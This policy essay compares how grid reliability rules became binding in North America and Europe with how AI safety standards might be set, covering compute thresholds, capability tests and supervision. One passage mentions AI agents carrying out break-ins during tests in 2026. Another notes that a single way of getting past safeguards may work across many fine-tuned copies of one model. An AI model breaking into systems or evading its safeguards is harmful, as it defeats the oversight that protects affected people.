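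The countries involved disagreed about who was at fault. The Italian and French energy regulators blamed the Swiss operators, who in their view had not kept to the N-1 criterion. Switzerland's federal energy office said the underlying cause was an unresolved conflict between the countries' interest in trading electricity and the technical limits of the lines. UCTE's investigators found fault on both sides. The Swiss had responded to the overload with too little urgency and had let trees grow too close to their lines. In Italy, many power plants had shut down early, when the country most needed them.

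Each account contained some truth, and nobody had the authority to choose between them. The operators had all declared they would follow UCTE's rules, but this gave Italy no claim against Switzerland if a Swiss company broke them. EU law alone could not solve the problem either, because Switzerland is not an EU member. UCTE therefore proposed combining a contract among all the operators with EU legislation, and having countries outside the EU write the same minimum rules into their national codes.

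The contract came first, since companies could sign it without waiting for parliaments. All of UCTE's members signed in July 2005, and this bound them to follow the Operation Handbook. UCTE approved the first three of the handbook's eight parts in 2005, including the one on operational security. It approved four more in 2006 and the last, on training operators, at the end of 2007.

The grid split apart on the evening of 4 November 2006, sixteen months after the contract took effect. The German operator E.ON Netz had switched off two lines over the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could pass safely beneath them. The shipyard had asked to bring the passage forward by three hours. E.ON Netz agreed, but it told the neighboring operators late and did not properly check whether its grid would still meet the N-1 criterion.

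The power moved to other lines, and one that led into the grid of a neighboring operator, RWE, came close to its limit. The two companies had set different limits at their ends of the line, and E.ON Netz's staff did not know that RWE's was lower. In 1965, operators in Ontario had similarly not known a relay's setting. Shortly after 22:10, E.ON Netz's staff changed the connections in a substation without calculating the effect. They expected this to reduce the load on the line, but it increased the load, and the line tripped almost at once.

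Lines across the continent then failed in a cascade that broke the grid into three parts, each with its own frequency. The western part was short of about 9,000 MW, and automatic load shedding cut off more than 15 million households. Operators reconnected the three parts within 40 minutes, and most customers had power back within two hours. UCTE's investigators named two main causes. E.ON Netz had not met the N-1 criterion and had coordinated poorly with its neighbors, although it had signed a contract to meet the criterion and coordinate with them.

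EU legislation followed slowly. A directive of January 2006, passed after the blackouts of 2003, required member states to ensure that their operators set minimum rules for network security. In 2009 the EU adopted the laws that created ENTSO-E and ACER and set up a procedure for writing binding technical codes. These laws were mainly intended to increase competition in energy markets, although the disturbance of 2006 strengthened the case for common operating rules. The detailed rulebook for running the grid became law only in 2017, fifteen years after the regulators in Rome had asked for more binding rules.

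### Do crises make binding rules?

Of the North American blackouts of 1965, 1977, 1982, 1996 and 2003, only the last led to a general system of enforceable standards. The earlier four each affected millions of people and led to investigations and recommendations. The 2003 blackout was the largest, but the utilities' position had also changed. In the 1960s they had offered a voluntary council as an alternative to legislation. By 2003 they had spent more than four years asking Congress for a law, and its text was already written.

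Competition explains this change of mind better than any blackout does. It led NERC's panel, the US energy secretary's task force and UCTE to the same conclusion within a few years. The blackout then gave legislators a reason to act on that conclusion, and First and Faugust credit it with creating the political momentum that the bill had lacked. The blackout therefore strongly influenced when Congress acted, but had less effect on the content of the law.

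The years of preparation shaped what Congress enacted, especially the law's reach across borders. Canadian utilities had backed the text, and the act requires the certified standards body to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico. If Congress had started drafting in the weeks after the blackout, it might well have given the job of writing standards to a federal agency, whose orders would not apply in Canada. But prepared texts also reflect their drafters' preferences. NERC's text let industry keep writing the standards, and Congress enacted that provision too.

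FERC and NERC took less than two years to get from the act to the first binding standards. If Congress had passed the text in 1999, standards could have been in force by 2001, two years before the blackout. They might still have lacked a rule on trees, but FirstEnergy would have risked penalties for inadequate monitoring tools. It would also have had to correct faults that auditors found, which it was not required to do in 2003.

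Even a one-in-ten chance of preventing the blackout, which caused $4 billion in damage by the lowest estimate, would have been worth $400 million. NERC's whole budget at the time was $13 million a year. Utilities spend far more than that on complying with the standards, so the standards were a worse deal than these figures suggest, but they were probably still worth the money.

It is harder to show that binding rules have prevented large failures, because the record so far, though encouraging, is far too short. Three of the blackouts the Task Force examined, those of 1965, August 1996 and 2003, cut off more than 20,000 MW each. That is about one every 14 years between 1965 and 2007. North America had no cascade of that size in the following 18 years, but if such blackouts had continued at random at the old rate, the chance of seeing none in that time would still have been a little more than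 one in four.

Smaller cascades still occurred. In September 2011, four years after the rules became mandatory, the loss of one line in Arizona blacked out about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. FERC and NERC found that operators had not been keeping to the N-1 criterion and could not see enough of their neighbors' grids, the same failings as in 2003.

Even when grid rules are binding, regulators still need crises to learn what the rules are missing. After a cold spell in 2011 shut down power plants in Texas, FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their plants against freezing, but did not require it. Mandatory standards for cold weather came only after a worse cold spell in February 2021 shut down many more plants and left over 4 million homes and businesses without power. Europe's binding rules did not prevent the blackouts in the Balkans in 2024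 or in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

Judging by this record, binding rules probably make large failures rarer but do not end them. They also allow a regulator to turn investigators' recommendations into obligations after a failure, as eventually happened in Texas. Otherwise, those recommendations may still not have been carried out when the next failure is investigated.

### Preparing AI rules before a disaster

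International AI safety rules are roughly where NERC's rules were in 1968. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks. They agreed to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No organization could penalize a company for breaking its promise.

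Frontier AI developers have less reason to yield to peer pressure than utilities on the early grid did. They compete with one another, as utilities did in the late 1990s, but they lack the shared wires that gave even those utilities a direct interest in one another's conduct. If the grid is any guide, voluntary AI commitments will hold for less than the 35 years that NERC's did.

Voluntary AI safety commitments can still be a useful starting point for binding rules, as NERC's voluntary guides were for the 83 standards of 2007. But the Task Force found some of those guides so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could treat inadequate practices as compliant. A developer's promise to test "appropriately" before release is also too vague. A promise to run a named test, at a stated level of effort, and to act on a stated result would give a future regulator something to enforce.

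Laws can also pass without a disaster, as in Ontario. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both did. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. Legislators already had that text to work from, and a year later they passed a milder version, SB 53, which the governor signed. It has lighter duties of publication and reporting.

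Advanced AI lacks an international text with broad support. Researchers have drafted treaties, but no coalition of developers and governments from rival countries supports any of them. NERC's text had such a coalition, which included Canadians, before the blackout. Building one for AI would be harder, and after a disaster it might be impossible. Italy and Switzerland are friendly neighbors, but within months of a blackout their authorities had published conflicting accounts of who was at fault. They kept cooperating partly because neither could easily disconnect from the other. If an AI model from one state did great harm in a rival state, the two governments would have much less reason to write common rules.

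Learning from blackouts also works because the grid can recover from them. Blackouts do kill people, but relays protect the equipment, so most of it is intact afterward and operators can restart it within hours or days. Some AI disasters might be similarly limited, such as an attack that takes a bank offline for a week, but a pandemic from a pathogen designed with a model's help would not be. Waiting for a disaster of that kind before making safety standards binding risks harm that cannot be undone.

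Investigators might not learn much from an AI disaster, either. After the 2003 blackout, they had time-stamped records from the grid, recordings of operators' phone calls, and burn marks about 36 feet up a tree, and they published a full account within eight months. After an attack with a downloaded model, investigators might have no such records and be unable to establish whether the model had made any difference. Legislators would then have to choose a remedy without knowing the cause.

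Smaller failures are more promising occasions for drafting rules. The 1996 blackouts did not produce a law, but within three years NERC had a text that Congress could later use. The break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 are AI's closest equivalent. The harm was limited, and the developers knew which models were responsible and had records of what the models had done. Governments and developers could use incidents like these to agree on a draft now, while there is no catastrophe to blame on anyone.

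A draft AI agreement would become outdated faster than NERC's 1999 draft did. NERC's draft still suited the grid in 2005 because high-voltage lines and power plants last for decades. An AI agreement that applied only above a fixed amount of training computation could miss dangerous models in well under six years, as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computation. NERC's draft avoided this problem by leaving out technical limits. It specified who would write the standards, who would approve them and who could impose penalties, and left the 83 standards for later.

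## Deciding who is covered and who writes the rules

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 left NERC and FERC to decide which companies must follow the reliability standards and what the standards require. NERC has since extended the standards to smaller wind and solar plants, and it is now trying to add the data centers that run AI. In both cases it acted only after equipment not covered by the standards had repeatedly disturbed the grid. Anyone writing AI standards will have to make the same two decisions about a technology that changes faster.

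### NERC's registry

The act covers all "users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage grid but excludes the local lines that deliver power to homes. Owners and operators are fairly easy to identify, but nobody has settled who counts as a user. FERC declined to define the word in 2006 and again in 2007, when it feared that a definition would be either too broad to be useful or too narrow to cover every company it should. FERC instead relied on NERC's compliance registry, a list of the companies that must follow the standards.

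First and Faugust explain that NERC's criteria for the list sort companies by what they do, into categories such as generator owner and transmission operator. Some categories have a minimum size. A generator normally counts if its capacity is more than 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly 20 MW) and it connects to the grid at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more. A catch-all, the materiality clause, directs NERC to register any company that it reasonably considers material to the grid's reliability, whatever the company's size.

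Each standard lists the categories of company it binds. Suppose a company owns a 50 MVA gas plant. One of NERC's six regional bodies notifies the company that it intends to register it as a generator owner. The company then looks up the standards for generator owners and can ignore the rest. If it disagrees with the registration, it can appeal within NERC and then to FERC. Companies have brought only about 35 such appeals since 2007 and taken about 10 of them to FERC, almost all before 2014. The registry held 1,200 to 1,400 companies for most of that time, so the numerical thresholds seem to leave little room for dispute.

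The 100 kV threshold caused more trouble. Higher-voltage lines carry more power over longer distances, so voltage is a rough guide to how far a failure can spread. In June 2007, lightning struck at or near a substation in Queens, and 137,000 customers in New York City lost power. The equipment that failed ran at 138 kV, but NERC let each region adapt the definition, and the region that includes New York had classed that equipment as local distribution, which put it outside the rules. Three other regions had their own variations of the definition.

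FERC ordered NERC to end this discretion in 2010 and approved a single definition in 2012. The definition keeps the 100 kV threshold and adds five inclusions and four exclusions for special cases. Companies can also ask NERC to exempt equipment that meets the definition but that the grid does not need. NERC expected many requests, but by July 2017 it had approved only six exemptions, along with 36 requests to include equipment. New York State challenged the definition in court and lost in 2015. The judges accepted the 100 kV threshold because it is only a preliminary boundary that NERC and FERC can adjust in particular cases.

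The regional variations are a warning for international AI standards. The regions had worked together for decades under FERC's authority, yet they did not share one definition until five years after the New York blackout. Countries in an AI agreement will also want to decide for themselves which models count as "frontier", and no agency will be able to overrule them.

### Wind and solar plants

Wind and solar plants feed the grid through inverters, which convert the plants' output into alternating current at the right frequency. When a fault elsewhere briefly disturbs the voltage, some inverters disconnect or stop supplying power for a moment, although conventional plants would keep running. Losing a single 30 MVA solar farm this way has little effect on the grid, but if fifty of them react to the same fault in the same way, the grid loses about 1,500 MW at once.

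NERC's definition missed such plants because a wind or solar farm counted only if the whole site exceeded 75 MVA and connected at 100 kV or more. The materiality clause did not help much, because NERC had applied it to individual companies and there was little precedent for applying it to a group whose members were each harmless alone. NERC published at least a dozen reports on these failures and issued voluntary guidance.

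FERC decided in 2022 that this was not enough. It ordered NERC to find and register the owners and operators of plants that together had a material effect on the grid, even if none did alone. FERC approved NERC's plan in 2023 and, in June 2024, new criteria that lowered the threshold to 20 MVA and 60 kV. NERC estimated that the new criteria would cover about 97.5 percent of the inverter-based plants on the high-voltage grid. The registry grew to more than 1,800 companies.

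The newly registered companies would first have to follow the existing standards in May 2026, according to *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that in August 2025 NERC was still asking FERC to change the definitions of "generator owner" and "generator operator" in the standards' glossary to match the wider registry. The first duties would therefore begin more than three years after FERC's order, although nobody seriously disputed that the plants were a risk.

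### Data centers

FERC saw early that a large customer might endanger the grid. In 2006 it rejected NERC's proposed definition of a "user", partly because it might leave out a big industrial customer that drew power directly from the high-voltage grid. Twenty years later, data centers are the main example of this risk.

In July 2024 a faulty line in the eastern United States caused several brief drops in voltage. Data centers nearby switched to their own backup power to protect their equipment, and about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared almost at once. A sudden loss of demand pushes up frequency and voltage, so operators have to turn plants down quickly. NERC (2026) reported that many such events, which planners had not predicted, had occurred in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022.

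NERC could not give orders to the data centers, because they were not on its registry. In 2026 it issued its highest level of alert to registered companies, mainly utilities and grid operators. They had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC also sent the alert to companies that had no large computing sites yet but might be asked to connect one.

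Meanwhile NERC was drafting a new registry category. The first version, dated 1 April 2026, covered computing sites of 20 MW or more that connected at 60 kV and held more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. The first two numbers match the new thresholds for wind and solar plants. After receiving comments, NERC split the category into owners and operators in August. It also raised the thresholds, according to *NERC Computational Load Registration*, a post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The standards that passed the final industry ballot in October apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above, according to Walton's (2026) *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.

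The higher threshold spares smaller sites the cost of compliance, but it partly reopens the gap that wind and solar plants had exposed. Thirty data centers of 49 MW each would stay off the registry, even though together they would draw 1,470 MW, almost as much load as dropped off the grid in July 2024. NERC could try to register them under the materiality clause, and FERC's treatment of solar farms gives it a precedent for counting them as a group. But NERC would have to show that they were a danger, and so far the evidence for such claims has come from past disturbances.

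*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported on 2 December that NERC had sent its proposal to FERC in November. FERC must now decide whether to approve it. These standards treat an AI company only as an electricity customer and do not address what its models can do. They could still be somewhat useful to an AI regulator, because NERC publishes its registry, and the new categories would show who owns and who operates each very large computing site.

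### How NERC makes a standard

Every standard starts with a written request that describes a problem and proposes the scope of a solution. For data centers, a NERC committee accepted the request on 18 March 2026 and appointed a drafting team, according to the American Public Power Association. Drafting teams consist largely of industry engineers. This one produced three new standards, which NERC opened for public comment until 18 September. The first covers studies and computer models before a site connects, the second covers the data a site must share in daily operation, and the third covers its protective equipment and recordings of disturbances.

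The industry then votes on the draft, which normally needs a two-thirds majority to pass. NERC groups the voters into segments, such as transmission owners, generating companies, large customers and government agencies, and weights the votes so that a segment cannot outvote the others just by having more members. If the draft passes, it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

FERC approves a standard if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. The act requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but bars it from deferring to NERC on how a standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves a standard, it must remand it to NERC, which writes the new version.

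FERC can also order a standard on a particular subject and set a deadline. It did so for data centers in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on 16 July. NERC had already planned to file its first standards by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could provide, so it made 31 December a binding deadline. It also asked for a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order does not include text for the standards.

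FERC has more influence over standards than its formal power to accept or refuse them suggests. It usually approves a standard, so that the rule takes effect, and at the same time orders NERC to improve it. It has seldom refused one. By First and Faugust's count, it had remanded only three standards, three interpretations of standards and one definition by 2025. When NERC submitted its first batch of 107 standards, FERC approved 83 and put the other 24 on hold until NERC supplied more information. It ordered changes to 56 of the 83, in more than 330 separate instructions. By March 2016 it had issued 819 instructions on standards in 76 orders.

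Companies complained that FERC was in effect writing the standards. FERC replied that NERC could always propose an alternative that worked equally well. Both sides had a point. Three hundred detailed instructions leave a drafting team much less freedom than the law suggests, but engineers still had to write requirements that would work on real equipment.

### Measured speed

In 2007 NERC told FERC that it could develop most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15. By 2010 the average time was 21.7 months, and NERC had dealt with only about 15 percent of the instructions on the first batch of standards. Part of the delay came from the number of instructions, but FERC also found that voters had used the ballot to delay a response to one of its orders indefinitely.

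FERC therefore required NERC to change its procedures. NERC and several trade associations objected that this would let FERC dictate the content of standards. FERC answered that NERC had to respond to an order but could choose how. A 2011 rule lets NERC's board step in if the normal process fails to produce a standard that FERC has ordered. The board can send the draft back with instructions, hold a technical conference followed by a vote that needs only 60 percent, or have a new draft written without the usual team.

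The board first used this power in 2024. A standard on how wind and solar plants must behave during disturbances had failed several ballots because voters disagreed about exemptions for existing plants that would be very expensive to modify. With FERC's deadline approaching, NERC held a technical conference. The drafters revised the text, and it passed an ordinary ballot. The board used the power again in early 2025, for a standard on cold weather.

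The data center standards reached FERC about eight months after the request for them was accepted, a little over a third of the 2010 average. NERC saved time by limiting the first set to the most urgent measures and leaving the rest for 2027. It had also done much of the groundwork, including a survey of the industry, before the request was accepted. AI standards could likewise start with a few narrow requirements and a fixed date for the next set.

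Still, the formal process accounts for only a small part of the delay. NERC was analyzing sudden losses of computing load in 2022, but its committee did not accept a request for a standard until 2026. A cold-weather standard took longer. NERC started to develop one after the cold spell of 2011 but ended the project because a committee had ranked extreme weather a low priority and considered voluntary guidelines adequate. It did not send FERC a standard until June 2021. An AI body that could draft a rule in eight weeks would face similar delays if it needed years to agree that the rule was necessary.

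### Does the industry have too much control?

Macey and colleagues think self-regulation stopped working well once competition had weakened utilities' incentives to keep the power reliable. Regulated monopolies had earned a generous return on their investments in reliability, and everyone knew whom to blame when the power failed. Macey and colleagues still regard expertise as the best argument for NERC, but think its members know more about traditional power plants than about batteries, flexible demand and small local grids.

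Their main criticism is that NERC favors incumbents. It wrote many of its standards for large plants that run all the time, and in their view it has been slow to adapt them to renewable power. They add that outdated standards help justify market rules that suit fossil fuels. They want the government to regulate reliability more directly. Captured regulators are often lax, but a strict standard can also serve incumbents if newcomers find it harder to meet.

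First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC, defend the model. They argue that the industry supplies technical knowledge that the government lacks, while FERC makes sure the results serve the public. They also point out that the worst tree-caused outage under the mandatory standards, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and stayed within two companies' systems, though they admit that luck may have played a part. Their article largely defends how their own agency has supervised NERC, though they wrote it in a personal capacity.

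The cold-weather standards are the best test of the two views, because FERC and the industry visibly disagreed about them. In the second set, NERC proposed to give existing power plants five years to install protection against freezing. Owners could declare themselves exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons. If a plant froze, its owner had to draw up a plan to fix the problem but faced no deadline for carrying it out. FERC approved the standards in 2023 and ordered NERC to shorten the five-year period, write objective criteria for exemptions and set deadlines for repairs.

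The proposal supports Macey and colleagues' suspicion, since the industry's process produced a rule with large loopholes even after hundreds of deaths. As the supervisor, FERC found the loopholes and ordered NERC to close them, which supports First and Faugust. But FERC could have ordered a cold-weather standard at any time after 2011. A supervisor that reviews what the industry sends it can correct a weak rule fairly reliably, but is much worse at noticing that a rule is missing.

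The evidence that NERC favors fossil fuels is less clear. The standard that kept failing in 2024 would have imposed costs on existing wind and solar plants, and the dispute was over how many of them to exempt. The ballot therefore seems to protect owners of existing equipment, including newer industries once they have built enough of it. Something similar would probably happen in AI, where today's newcomers would have their own models to protect within a few years.

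### Drawing the line for AI models

Existing AI laws use the amount of computation in training as a threshold, much as NERC uses voltage. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

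Training computation has some of the advantages of voltage. A developer can estimate it before training starts and so know which rules will apply. The main difference is that anyone can look up a power line's voltage, but outsiders have to rely on the developer for an accurate count of operations.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 9 × 10^25 operations for this model. That is nine times the European threshold and 10 percent below the Californian one. If the company has no larger model, California does not count the company as a frontier developer.

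Suppose university tests show that this model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen as well as any model above the line. California's SB 53 has no materiality clause, so the state cannot bring the model under the law based on those results. The legislature would have to change the definition. The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting in 2027, but a developer could release several models in the time it takes to pass an amendment.

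The company could also improve the model while staying below the threshold. SB 53 counts later training by the developer, so another 1.5 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and make the law apply. But the company could stop at a total of 9.9 × 10^25, or let the model compute for longer each time it answers a question, which is not training. More efficient training would also help the company. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below California's threshold.

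Regulators could instead set the boundary with tests of dangerous capabilities. These tests measure the capabilities the rules are meant to address, but they can't be run until a model exists. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer whose model is near the boundary has an incentive to try less. If the rules cover only models that fail a test, somebody must first decide which models to test.

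Combining the two methods, as NERC combines numbers with judgment, would work better. Developers whose models exceeded a computation threshold would have to run a short set of tests, and which of them took on the full duties would depend on the results. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, the developer in the example would have to run the tests regardless of its own opinion of the model. A materiality clause would cover the rare dangerous model below the threshold.

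The AI Act already has most of these parts. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. On coverage, the EU's law is closer to NERC's practice than California's is, and it is the better starting point for an international standard.

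Neither law deals well with the problem that solar farms posed. Suppose a thousand companies each adapt the same freely downloadable model for their customers. None of the adapted models matters much alone, but they probably share the original's weaknesses, so one method of getting past the safeguards might work on all of them. FERC's solution would treat them as a group. A registry could list each adapted model under its original, and regulators could then count users across the whole family. This would not settle who has to fix the weakness when the original developer no longer controls the copies.

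### Who would write AI standards?

NERC's history gives some idea of how the FINRA-style body that Thomas proposes, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring, would behave.

A ballot like NERC's would give a handful of AI companies far more power than any utility has. If five frontier developers each had one vote and a standard needed two-thirds, four would have to agree, so any two could block a rule. NERC spreads its votes over hundreds of companies with different interests. An AI body could similarly give votes to cloud providers, independent testers, and the banks and hospitals that depend on AI. But those voters would know less about training frontier models, so the five developers would still dominate the drafting. It would be safer to let the developers draft and comment, and leave the vote to a board they do not control.

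The government supervisor would also need a remedy for delay. FERC can already set deadlines, and the one for data centers seems to have worked. But if NERC sends back a poor standard, FERC can only wait for another. The history of cold-weather standards supports Thomas's idea of letting the AI supervisor impose its own rule at that point. It also suggests a duty that matters at least as much, and that FERC did not have in the years after 2011. The supervisor should publish, perhaps twice a year, a list of the risks for which no standard exists and its reasons for not ordering one.

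American constitutional law supports the same conclusion. Courts allow private bodies to help make public rules if a government agency keeps control. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could check whether the rules fitted the law but could not change them. Congress gave the Commission that power the following month, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023. FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards either, but it judges whether they serve the public interest and can order new ones, so NERC's legal position is probably stronger than the racing authority's was under the original law. A new AI body would invite a lawsuit if its supervisor had the same limits as FERC, and could more easily survive one with Thomas's stronger supervisor.

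A stronger supervisor could bring the creeping government control that the Cato Institute's commentary warns about. FERC's 819 instructions show that this can happen even under a law meant to prevent it. The risk seems worth taking for AI because the companies are so few and so large that a weak supervisor would have little chance of resisting them.

None of this would make the rules legitimate abroad. Canadian utilities helped found the system that NERC now runs, and they vote on its standards. A body of American AI developers, under an American agency, would have no comparable claim to authority over a company in Paris or Hangzhou. If it also decided which foreign models could be sold in the United States, as Thomas proposes, other governments would reasonably suspect it of protecting its members. Giving foreign developers votes and places on drafting teams would weaken that suspicion.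 This would be easiest at the start, before the American companies had written rules around their own practices.

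## Making one rule binding in several sovereign states

An American standard has no legal force in Montreal or Zurich. But companies on a shared grid need to follow the same rules, or careful countries will suffer from others' carelessness, as Ontario did in 2003. North America and continental Europe both solved this problem without a single treaty among all the countries on the grid. In North America, one body writes the standards and each jurisdiction adopts them under its own law. Europe's grid operators bound one another by contract in 2005, and since 2019 a newer contract has extended EU law to operators outside the EU.

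### One text, many regulators

Shortly after the 2003 blackout, Canada's energy ministers set up a working group, which then formed a joint oversight group with American officials. According to the Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference, the joint group wanted a single organization, independent of the industry and backed by legislation, to write and enforce standards for the whole interconnected grid. Canada's provinces would give the standards legal force themselves, so Canada did not hand its authority to an American agency. Canadians also help write the standards by serving on NERC's drafting teams, and in 2015 they held three of the 11 seats on its board, including the chair.

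Once its board has approved a standard, NERC files it with FERC and the Canadian regulators. FERC cannot rewrite the text, but some provincial regulators can and do where necessary. Others post the text for a set comment period and hold a formal review only if somebody raises a problem, so an uncontroversial standard passes with little work.

Ontario adopted NERC's standards quickly because it already had a legal framework for them. Its Electricity Act of 1998 recognizes NERC as a standards authority, and the province's grid operator, the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), enforces the standards through the electricity market rules. According to IESO's *Reliability Standards Framework*, the operator posts each standard within seven days of learning that it has been approved, which starts a review by the Ontario Energy Board. Companies in Ontario answer only to IESO for their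 compliance, so the regional body that covers the northeastern United States and eastern Canada checks only IESO.

Alberta kept more control over the text of its standards. Under a 2007 regulation, a NERC standard applies there only to the extent that the Alberta Electric System Operator adopts it. Companies must follow the resulting "Alberta reliability standard", which may differ from NERC's version, so a company with power plants on both sides of Alberta's border may have to comply with two versions of the same rule.

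Quebec was much slower. By early 2015 its regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, had adopted 43 NERC standards but had set an effective date, 1 April 2015, for only 12 of them. The other 31 were not binding on anyone, so the number adopted overstated Quebec's progress. The United States had about 105 standards in force by then, and its first 83 had been mandatory for nearly eight years. Quebec's delay was less dangerous than it would have been in Ontario, because Quebec is a separate synchronous area and disturbances there spread less easily to its neighbors.

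The Ministers' Conference blames the slow pace mainly on Canada's constitutional division of powers and differences in the design of provincial regulators. It also concludes that mandatory standards had largely dealt with the causes of the 2003 blackout. The governments were judging their own work generously, since few standards had taken effect in Quebec.

Separate adoption also lets each government choose its enforcer. Saskatchewan lists SaskPower, the province's own electric utility, as its regulatory authority for reliability. Prince Edward Island, which gets most of its electricity from New Brunswick, had no formal agreement with NERC in 2015 and relied on contracts between the two provinces' utilities.

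NERC's standards, some with local changes, are now mandatory in eight Canadian provinces, according to NERC's *North America*. Mexico borrowed more selectively. The first grid code under its 2013 and 2014 electricity reforms, which its regulator approved in March 2016, incorporated ten NERC standards. NERC's western regional body has monitored compliance with certain standards in the part of Baja California that connects to California's grid, under an agreement with Mexico's state utility.

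### A contract between grid operators

UCTE's operators began with a contract because they worked under more than twenty national legal systems. *UCTE Multilateral Agreement* (de Francisci, 2004) told European regulators, on the association's behalf, that UCTE would later work with them to extend the same rules to power plants and other grid users.

The Multilateral Agreement set out the operators' legal obligations in a contract and put all the technical rules in an annex, the Operation Handbook. UCTE could revise or add to the handbook without reopening the contract. This was useful from the start, because most of the handbook was unfinished when the contract took effect.

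Every member had to sign before the contract could take effect, since UCTE regarded the security of a connected grid as indivisible. UCTE's *Annual Report 2005* counts 33 operators in 23 countries. Such a rule gives a veto to the least prepared company, which cannot honestly promise to obey standards it does not yet meet. UCTE solved this with addenda, in which an operator declared that it was temporarily breaking a particular rule.

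Suppose an operator would have only 150 MW of reserve until a new plant opened in two years, but the handbook required 200 MW. Its addendum would state the 50 MW shortfall and commit the operator to ending it in a specified way by a specified date. It would also set out interim measures that the other operators accepted as safe, such as buying reserve from a neighbor. Once UCTE's steering committee approved the addendum, it would become part of the contract. The operator could then sign truthfully, and its neighbors would know about the shortfall before an emergency.

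UCTE planned to collect every signature by 25 November 2004, but the contract did not take effect until 1 July 2005. Signing then became a condition of membership. The contract gave every operator the same rights and duties whether or not its country belonged to the EU, which no EU law could have done.

In 2005 ERGEG, the joint advisory group of Europe's energy regulators, objected that this was a private contract, which covered only what operators owed one another. Only an operator could complain of a breach, and the penalty was publicity. A factory that lost power because an operator had ignored the handbook could not use the contract against that operator. Regulators also had no legal basis for approving the contract. ERGEG worried about the exemptions in the addenda, found the handbook's definition of the N-1 criterion too imprecise, and noted that UCTE had not yet added the lessons of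 Italy's blackout to the handbook. It wanted to keep the contract and supplement it with EU and national law.

These criticisms were fair, and the November 2006 disturbance, which a signatory caused, supported them. But the contract improved with use. By 2008, an operator that declared non-compliance had to file a plan to correct it and report regularly on progress, according to UCTE's *CMP 2008* (2008). That made it harder for a temporary exemption to become permanent unnoticed.

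### EU law by contract

The EU's 2017 rulebook gave regulators most of what ERGEG had asked for. It is law in every member state. Anyone can complain about an operator to the national regulator, which must normally decide within two to four months.

The regulation leaves many technical methods for the operators to write. If operators cannot agree on a method that applies across the EU, they vote. A proposal passes if operators from at least 55 percent of member states (currently 15 of 27) support it and those states contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. National regulators then have six months to approve the proposal together, and if they fail to agree, ACER decides. A member state can therefore be bound by a rule that both its operator and its regulator opposed.

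EU grid rules do not bind Switzerland, whose lines carry power between Germany, France and Italy. The EU cannot regulate Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, but it can regulate the companies that Swissgrid deals with. Under the European Commission's regulation, EU operators "shall endeavour" to reach an agreement with outside operators within 18 months, including arrangements for the outsiders to comply with the regulation's obligations. Although this only required EU operators to try, it led to the Synchronous Area Framework Agreement, which took effect on 14 April 2019, about a month after the deadline. ENTSO-E's *First milestone of future synchronous connection of the Baltic power system* (2019) describes the agreement as ensuring compliance with the EU's network codes, the common technical rules for European grids.

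ENTSO-E's *List of Parties* names 26 companies from the EU and seven from outside it: the grid operators of Switzerland, Ukraine, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. Swissgrid's *SAFA* states that the company has bound itself by contract to obey the network codes and the rules the operators develop to implement them.

New EU rules reach Switzerland through the contract's annexes. When EU regulators approve certain technical documents, the annex on frequency control records that all parties accept them and makes them part of the contract. But the annex still has to be amended, because EU approval alone does not bind all the parties in the same way. A proposal on the website of ERU, the Czech energy regulator, explains that the operators had to amend the annex for this reason when they introduced a new list sorting control areas into larger blocks.

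The operators approved a revised list of blocks for that annex, ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), on 26 November 2024. Regulators then had to approve the list, and it entered the annex on 7 July 2025, more than seven months later. Changes that need only the operators' consent can move faster. Amendments 13, 14 and 15 entered the annex 13 months before amendment 12, which needed regulators' approval and entered in July 2022. The operators made 33 amendments to the annex between December 2019 and December 2025. About half changed tables of numerical targets, a routine kind of update that would be very cumbersome if every country had to ratify it.

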